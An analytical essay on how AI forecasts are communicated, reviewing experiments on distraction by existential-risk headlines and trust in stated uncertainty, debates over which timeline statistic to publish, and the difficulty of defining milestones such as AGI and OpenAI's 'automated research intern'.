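Some critics think that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

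Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The first experiment asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The question runs together what AI can do and what it will do, much as Clark's opening sentence did. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that it might conflate likelihood and impact, so the second experiment asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be. The third asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers compared with the control group:

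| What people rated | Scale | First test | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (P under 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (P under 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

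Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. If none of the 69 effects were real, we would still expect three or four to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

If the existential headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in May fell, and that rating rose slightly in the larger June experiment. The fall in May was probably chance, but it was close enough to significance that "do not distract" in the paper's title is a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* omits that caution and says the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

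The headlines also changed beliefs about existential risk less than a summary might suggest. The rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. When the June experiment asked about the same capability on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and could have been chance (P = 0.25). All the effects the paper reports for existential harm are on the "capability" question. Someone can come to think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking a catastrophe is more likely in the next ten years.

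Still, the headlines had some effect on Hoes and Gilardi's participants, which counts against the idea that people simply shut out messages about death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI risk, argues that reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. Hoes and Gilardi's participants only had to rate statements, though, and their ratings don't show whether such messages lead people to act, as campaigners want.

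Forecasts of extinction could distract institutions from AI's present harms even if they don't distract individual readers. A government with one AI safety budget might spend it all on preventing extinction and have nothing left to investigate biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

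### Does admitting uncertainty cost a forecaster trust?

Forecasters might leave out a range or a probability because they fear that doubt will make them look incompetent. The best evidence on this fear concerns statistics rather than forecasts. In the first experiment by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The average ratings over all three topics were:

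| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal statement reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four such experiments, the range did lower trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03), and the verbal statement had a small one (0.21).

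The range also gave people more information, so the comparison doesn't only test numbers against words. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean a thousand people or half a million, so readers had good reason to trust the figure less. Later experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information more than a range did. Only one of two studies found this effect on trust in the source.

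The way a range is written also affects trust. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues tried seven ways of expressing doubt about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range without the 116,000 did, and so did writing "±99,000". Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not change how certain people thought the number was, compared with the bare figure.

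Van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment used migration figures, a subject on which Britons are divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected them no differently from other people. The researchers then tested their findings on 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they did not differ significantly from the other groups in how much they trusted the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

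If people treat AI forecasts the same way, Kokotajlo expressed his uncertainty in two of the less helpful ways when he wrote "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". "Around" probably conveyed very little doubt, and admissions like "lots of uncertainty" lower trust when they aren't quantified.

But findings about unemployment figures may not apply to AGI forecasts. The government could in principle count every unemployed person, whereas nobody can check a date for AGI in advance. AI forecasts also have very wide ranges. The range of 17,000 to 215,000 was wide too, with a top more than 12 times its bottom, and it reduced trust only slightly. Even so, readers might react differently to a forecaster whose interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

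*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecast. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people who had to choose preferred the advisor who expressed uncertainty. The one exception was that people disliked hearing a confident-seeming advisor add "probably".

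These results help explain why people can prefer confident forecasters without wanting false certainty. An advisor can be confident that the chance is 53%. Rivera would probably lose little by saying "there is a 53% chance", and more by saying "I'm not sure, but I'd guess 53%". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an advisor's. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, though some of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

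Participants in these studies had an advisor to help them predict something. Someone who sees an AI forecast in a news feed hasn't asked for advice and may never make a forecast of their own. A reader could also trust Rivera completely and still misread her 53%.

### What nobody seems to have tested

Menon and Zhang varied the date of an AI forecast. No published experiment appears to have varied only the probability, so we don't know whether the public responds differently to a 10% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 than to a 60% chance. The effect of the source is also unclear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The texts differed in author, argument and style, so the experiment couldn't show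 which of these caused a difference in the experts' reactions. The participants were also experts, who presumably knew many of the arguments already.

The most important gap is that nobody seems to have tested whether people understand an AI forecast better when it comes with a definition. The closest study is a 2019 survey experiment, described in GovAI's *Appendix C*, on what the American public considers to be AI, automation, machine learning and robotics. It can help show what people have in mind when they read those words, but not whether a definition would change that.

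The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group "a 60% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028" and another group the same sentence with Clark's closing definition, which requires a frontier model. Both groups would then read descriptions of the tuner, the small builder, the supervised builder and the runaway, and say which would make the forecast come true. If 40% of people correctly ruled out the small builder without the definition and 50% did with it, fewer than 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also ask the same people how likely they think the event is, how much it worries them and what they want the government to do, to see whether understanding the forecast better changes those answers.

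## Which number should a forecaster put first, if any?

A headline has room for one number, or perhaps two. Rivera's forecast contains many more, and people who publish AI forecasts disagree about which should come first. The usual choice is the median date. Others want the date by which the chance reaches 10%, or a wide range of dates, and some critics want no number at all for the risk of human extinction. If a newspaper had reported Rivera's forecast on the day she made it, 31 December 2026, the four policies might have produced these headlines:

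| What comes first | Headline | What a reader might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | "Even chance of AI doing month-long software projects by August 2030" | It will happen in about 2030 |
| 10% date | "One-in-ten chance of AI doing month-long software projects by July 2027" | An emergency next year, and a false alarm if nothing happens |
| Range | "AI may do month-long software projects by July 2027, or not until after 2040" | Nobody knows, so there is no hurry |
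| No number | "AI may soon do month-long software projects, forecaster warns" | Anything from next year to the next decade |

All four headlines are consistent with her beliefs, but they omit her condition that no government halts the training of larger models. The last column is guesswork, because nobody appears to have shown people such headlines and asked what they expect.

### The median date

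When the AI Futures Project reviewed its authors' old forecasts of AGI, it compared medians, because it had more past data on them than on any other statistic. Medians also make it easy to compare forecasters, but they can exaggerate a disagreement. The three researchers in *AI Timelines* had medians decades apart, yet their distributions overlap a lot, as Toby Ord points out in *Broad timelines*.

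Ord mainly objects that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years". He hasn't measured this, but if he is right, the mistake is large. Rivera's median is in mid-August 2030, but she gives only a 16% chance to the two years centred on that date, so readers would be confident of something she thinks probably won't happen.

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 40% chance of ever being reached has no median date to report, because the chance is below 50% for every date. For the same reason, forecasters usually state the risk of extinction as a probability by some date.

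### The 10% date

*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the headline should be the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI. The author thinks AGI could kill everyone, and wants a global treaty banning superintelligent AI to be in place by then. If governments aimed for the median date instead, they would accept a 50% chance of being too late.

This is sound reasoning about deadlines. Ord gives a similar example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano probably won't erupt, but it would be irresponsible for the mayor to act as if it won't.

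The post put the 10% date in 2026, based on a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets. In the comments, a critic objected that the milestone in these forecasts need not be dangerous. The milestone in one of the Metaculus questions, for example, is a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The author replied that the argument was missing a step and added it to the post: AGI could automate AI development, which would quickly lead to superintelligence.

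The critic still objected that a company could train one existing model on all four tasks without making it good at anything else. The author agreed but said that nobody seemed to be doing this. I think the objection defeats the date but not the principle. If a system that passes the four tests has only a 50% chance of being able to automate AI research, then a 10% chance of such a system means a 5% chance of automated AI research, and the 10% date for that dangerous event is later. The critic proposed forecasting automated AI research directly. The author agreed that this would be more relevant but worried that by the time anyone could confirm the milestone, it might be too late to act.

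One advantage of the 10% date, which the post doesn't mention, is that Rivera's changes little if a newspaper drops her condition that no government halts training. She puts the chance of a halt at 20%. Allowing for that moves her 10% date from the start of July 2027 to the middle of August, while her median moves from August 2030 into 2031 or 2032.

The main weakness of the 10% date is that nine out of ten such dates will pass without the milestone being reached, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster will also have to keep replacing them. If Rivera reaches July 2027 without the milestone and learns nothing else, her next 10% date is in mid-December. If that passes too, the next is in June 2028. A newspaper that always led with the 10% date would announce a new one about every six months, and readers who took each as a prediction would soon ignore them.

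Readers may well take an early date as the forecast itself, because early dates are often repeated. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* suggests that people are more likely to repeat guesses that AGI will come "shockingly soon" because those are more interesting. The choice of statistic can also matter a lot. The post reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 50% by 2081. Interpolating between the first two figures puts their 10% date around 2039, more than 40 years before their median.

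### A range of dates

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree so much that it would be unreasonable to be confident in any narrow range of years, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

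Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a clever policymaker, who eventually concludes that forecasters have "no idea when it will happen" and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the distribution, but he prefers it to "4 years". He also worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, people will dismiss everyone associated with it, and he expects some of this in 2027.

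A range has its own problems. Ord expects some ministers to treat it as permission to believe whichever date suits them. Very wide intervals may also tell readers little. Rivera's 80% interval has no definite end, and one reader of Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195.

Another reader objected that the milestones Ord suggests are as vague as AGI. They include AI being able to take over from humanity, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubling the rate of technological progress. People could argue for years about whether any of these had happened, and the milestones might be reached at very different times. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would help him estimate how long people have left to prepare. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered it,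 but they know to rope themselves together before they get there. This is a good defence of planning with a vague milestone, but it doesn't help readers compare two forecasters who may have different milestones in mind.

A third reader asked how to explain this to friends who don't think in distributions. He had tried saying "between 2030 and 2040", but people seemed to find that vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is short and easy to remember, but it brings back the problem of verbal hedges, because "can't rule out" could describe a 1% chance as well as the 45% chance Rivera gives her milestone before 2030.

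Someone else proposed giving three numbers, as American universities do when they publish admitted students' test scores. Rivera would then give a 25% chance by the end of April 2028, 50% by August 2030 and 75% by May 2037. The reader with the friends thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. That was a guess, which an experiment could test. Adamczewski recommends two points for the same reason Ord recommends a range.

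### No number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not use estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing these estimates. They think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

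One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. titotal makes much the same point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate, but only of the risk from today's AI.

The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no such theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

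That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. After that, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't show whose judgement to trust about very unlikely events. If a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, and the event doesn't happen, the error adds only 0.0001 to their Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

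I think this overstates the difficulty, because we could look only at the events to which someone gave 1% instead of comparing total scores. If there were 300 unrelated ones and none happened, her 1% would probably be too high, since an accurate forecaster would see that only about 5% of the time. But those events would be things like coups and bank failures, and being good at judging them might not make her good at judging extinction, so the lack of similar cases remains a problem.

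Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that numbers don't even convey alarm reliably. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

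### What the numbers are for

Earlier that year on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had defended assigning probabilities to one-off events. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing by 2050, but "unlikely" could describe both. He thinks a percentage is the clearest way to state an opinion, even one based on little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they doubt that anyone has a good enough basis for this particular AI forecast.

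Alexander also argues that a probability needn't show how much the forecaster knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in either direction. The 50% is enough for a single bet, but a government also has to decide whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose both coins land heads ten times in a row. The chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is now about 92% for the other, if every degree of bias was equally likely at first. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want an explanation with each number, though as Alexander says, we can ask for one without giving up the number.

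Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a risk that might be "negligible", a word that people will interpret differently. She imagined someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, and who sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If that attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand.

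These numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's original estimate. This was probably a slip, but it helps her case. If the person had called extinction "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

Numbers also show how far apart people are. *AI Risk timelines* gave a 10% chance of AGI in 2026 alone, while a commenter on the post put the chance by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Both writers might have called AGI in 2026 "unlikely", although their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

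A commenter on AI as Normal Technology estimated the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying five probabilities (95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%), which gives about 1%. Another reader then disputed the steps one at a time, which is easier than disputing an estimate based only on a feeling. But the first commenter's final estimate was about one in 10,000, on the grounds that such predictions resemble the beliefs of doomsday cults and that detailed forecasts of the distant future have a poor record. That adjustment changed the estimate more than any single step did, and it was the kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

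Other readers thought the conclusion of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay didn't follow from its argument, because if nobody knows the risk, they can't know that restricting AI would be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but one reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Another pointed out that any choice between priorities reflects a judgement about what is likely. A government that refuses to use an estimate still has to decide how much to spend on the problem.

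This dispute gives Rivera no reason to withhold her numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them and forecasters can build up a record. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was 88%, and the actual result was 81%. If the forecasters had predicted only "strong progress", nobody could have measured their error.

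### Should forecasters just say "AGI is near"?

Some people who work on AI safety have argued about whether the public can take in a probability at all. In one online discussion, a participant claimed that forecasters can communicate only one idea at a time, and that people will round off the word "probably" whatever a forecaster says. He thought it better for them to round it to "AGI is near" than to "AGI is not near", because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. He concluded that forecasters should talk as if AGI is near unless there is extremely strong evidence that it isn't.

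His critics agreed that many people will hear "there's a good chance AGI is near" as "AGI is near". But they thought the people most worth convincing can tell the difference and will distrust anyone who claims to know the date. The discussion had also begun with a question about what people in the field should tell each other, where accuracy matters more. The participant admitted he had missed this.

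Rounding is a risky policy for forecasters, even if the public does it anyway. Rivera's 53% by the end of 2030 assumes no government halt and rounds up to "it will happen". Allowing for a possible halt lowers it to 42%, which rounds down to "it won't". Readers would get opposite messages because of a condition they never saw. The benefits are also doubtful, since earlier dates generally didn't increase support for protective policies in Menon and Zhang's experiment. The harm could be large, because people who believe that AGI is imminent may stop saving money or abandon useful long-term work.

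### Decisions and comprehension

The disagreement about headline numbers is partly about what the audience has to decide. Ord was considering whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He thought there was roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book kept about 80% of its expected value. He needed the probability of arrival within five years, which he couldn't have got from his median or his 10% date.

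Suppose a company would lose $10 million if Rivera's milestone arrived before it had retrained its engineers. It can finish the retraining by the start of 2028 or, for $1 million less, by the start of 2029. Rivera gives the milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2028, so waiting has an expected cost of $1.5 million, or $1.2 million if we allow for a government halt. The company should therefore pay the extra $1 million to finish earlier, but if the difference were $2 million, it should wait. The treaty campaigner has far more to lose and would care about much smaller probabilities, perhaps well below 10%. A person whose plan works equally well at any date may not need a timeline, as one campaigner for a pause in AI development has argued.

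Experiments can't tell us which of these decisions matters most, but they could settle whether people read a median as a fixed date, whether a range makes them think there is no hurry, and whether three numbers confuse them. Researchers could show each of Rivera's four headlines to a different group and ask everyone for the chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The best headline would be the one whose readers gave answers closest to 20%, 53% and 85%.

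Until somebody does this, a forecaster who doesn't know what her readers have to decide could give probabilities for two fixed dates, one near and one distant. Rivera's headline would then be "AI has 35% chance of doing month-long software projects by end of 2028, 85% by end of 2040". It is longer than the others, but readers can see that she expects the milestone eventually but not by 2028. Because the dates are fixed, next year's headline can also show whether her probabilities have changed.

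## How can forecasters state definitions so that readers share them?

Rivera's headline gives a 35% chance by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2040, but readers will still misread it if they picture the wrong event. "Month-long software projects" is clearer than "AGI", but one reader may think of a phone app and another of a bank's payment system. Forecasters have tried to define such events with lists of tests, named milestones, graded scales and scores. They usually have to compromise, because the events that are easiest to check are seldom the ones people care about.

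### Tests written out in advance

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, and each requires one system to pass four tests. An older copy of the easier question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but Metaculus now calls the same milestone "weakly general AI". The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a February 2026 copy of it, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats its tests on a play-money prediction market.

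| Kind of test | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd-style language puzzles | 90% on average across a large set of exam questions in many subjects |
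| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages | 90% on a set of programming problems |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

These tests are far more specific than "AGI", but they leave room for argument. The harder question requires a system to pass its Turing test "reliably", but accepts a single demonstration. The easier one accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass, so a company could settle the question without running the tests. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts he has chosen vote.

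Both questions also require a "unified" system, so four specialised programs bundled together wouldn't pass. In the discussion below *AI Risk timelines*, the post's author took this to mean that any system that passed would be able to do many other things. But the rule requires that the system can explain its answers, and a specially trained network could still do that, so the rule doesn't exclude the special training that the post's critic had in mind. The critic added that if forecasters read "unified" in different ways, their combined date isn't a forecast of any one event.

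Some traders on Manifold share this doubt about the harder question. In the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they put a 76% chance on the system that settles the Metaculus question not deserving the name AGI. That figure is weak evidence, because very few people had traded in the market and its creator will decide the answer by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

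A test can also be too hard for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when Metaculus forecasters expected the easier milestone on 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. That date passed, and people were still arguing about the question in 2026. The question may stay open only because no company has bothered to put one system through all four tests.

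The critic's worst example was a Metaculus question about AI that can design other AI. To satisfy it, an AI has to build a system "from scratch" that can transcribe human speech. According to the critic, any modern coding model can already do this by writing a standard training script of under 100 lines and downloading public recordings, though the result would be a mediocre copy of existing systems. The question's background text describes building a system to a specification as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but an AI that can follow a known design can't necessarily find a better one. Some forecasters thought the condition had already been met, while others were presumably forecasting something much more impressive.

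### New names for milestones

The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI in its model by naming narrower milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A TED-AI, short for "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The unfamiliar names help because a reader who has never heard of a TED-AI will know to look it up, whereas almost everyone already has some idea of what AGI means. The names also let Kokotajlo and Lifland give dates for the same thing. But a newspaper won't print "TED-AI" without explaining it, and the journalist may well explain it as "AGI" or "superintelligence".

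Outsiders would also struggle to tell when either milestone had been reached. A company could have an Automated Coder and still keep its programmers, because they understand the old code or because the company doesn't trust the new system. Companies publish the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a poor indicator of either milestone. If people write only 20% of a company's code, that 20% could be the part no AI can write.

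### Scales and scores

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, the scale separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. This distinguishes a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at one narrow task, from early chatbots, which could attempt many tasks but weren't very good at them.

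This distinction explains some of the arguments about whether AGI already exists. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, said that "we got AGI when we started to have language" (quoted in Musser 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Others now use the term for something close to superintelligence. People who use these different definitions could agree about everything a particular model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

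But the scale doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must do well. Suppose an AI reaches the 95th percentile on 60% of office tasks and the 20th percentile on the rest. It is an expert if "most tasks" means more than half, but not even competent if it means 90%. The same problem affects newer scales, such as the five levels of self-improving AI that Chinese researchers proposed in September 2026. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people do most of the development at the lower levels, while at higher ones the AI finds its own weaknesses and eventually improves how it improves itself. A reader without the table of levels couldn't interpret a forecast of "Level 4 by 2029".

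*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) used a battery of tests instead. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and used a theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. Each area is worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories.

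The ten parts of a score like this show where an AI is weak, but the total can hide a fatal gap. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90% and still be unable to learn its employer's name. Readers told that "GPT-5 is nearly 60% of the way to AGI" may also assume that the remaining 40% will be no harder than the rest, and someone who sees "60% AGI" in a headline could take it for a probability.

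Forecasters who use a test score also need to specify how the test is run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it scored 62.7% with the standard software that every company's model can use. A forecast that AI would "score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have come true only if the first result counted. The organisation behind the test said that it was "not claiming" Astra was AGI.

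### Easy to settle or worth knowing

The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* asks what a forecaster should want to know, and rejects most of the popular terms. It criticises "AGI" as vague and as emphasising generality, although people mostly care about what AI can do. According to the post, a clearer definition is AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but such AI will come after the developments that need attention.

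"Transformative AI" is AI that precipitates a change as large as the industrial revolution. This definition has a subtler problem, because whether a system qualifies can depend on what people build later and not only on what the system can do. Suppose the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause such a change if nobody improved it, and the AI of 2026 would take one. The 2026 system would cause the change first, so the 2025 system might not count as transformative, even though it could also have transformed the world.

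The post also has a checklist for anyone who asks other people about their timelines:

- Does the forecast assume that no catastrophe happens first?
- Is it the person's independent impression, or have they taken other people's views into account?
- Does it give the date when the AI exists, or when building it becomes feasible?
- Does it assume that safety concerns will not slow progress?

Asking these questions would have revealed several of the confusions in published forecasts. The last two, for instance, cover the AI Futures Project's change from forecasting what will happen to forecasting what is technically feasible. But the author wrote the questions for surveys of people who already know a lot about forecasting. Newspaper readers can't question a forecaster, so the checklist helps only if the forecaster publishes the answers.

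A forecaster who wants an event that is easy to settle can use a proxy, which is something checkable that tends to accompany what matters. *Long list of AI questions* proposes many, including the year in which somebody sells the 10,000th car that can drive itself anywhere. The rationale is that if engineers can't build a car that drives as well as a person in all circumstances, they probably can't build an AI capable of destroying the world. Car sales are easy to count, but the reasoning may be wrong, because an AI could become dangerous through its skill with computers long before it can drive well in all circumstances. For quantities that nobody publishes, the list relies on the best estimate of a "resolution council", which leaves more to judgement but allows more interesting questions.

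Precise rules also encourage people to look for loopholes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes forecasting platforms as "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A forecaster can spend more effort working out how moderators will read a clause than thinking about AI.

Rivera could reduce the problem by giving two probabilities. She already gives a 53% chance that an AI will finish 90 of the 100 projects by the end of 2030. She could add that, if it does, there is a 40% chance that software companies will cut their engineering staff by half within two years. Readers who care about jobs would then know that she gives about a 21% chance of both happening, and anyone who thought the test irrelevant could disagree with the 40% without disputing the 53%.

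### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fuller automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone, which it had defined and judged itself. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

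That is a fairly modest claim. A system that works "under human direction" may need a lot of direction, and the evidence OpenAI published is consistent with that definition. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

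The definition is too broad because it sets no success rate, no limit on human help and no rule for choosing the tasks. A system that finished one in 20 of its multi-day tasks with someone correcting it every hour would arguably qualify, as would one that finished 19 in 20 after a single instruction. OpenAI reports an intervention rate only for tasks of up to eight hours, well short of "a few days", and it used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded.

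Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and "published the grade". OpenAI's claim may still be true, and the article described the measurements as probably accurate, but companies' judgements of their own progress can be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. OpenAI could have avoided much of the doubt by letting outsiders choose the tasks and by publishing a pass mark when it set the goal, such as completing half of all two-day tasks with no more than one intervention.

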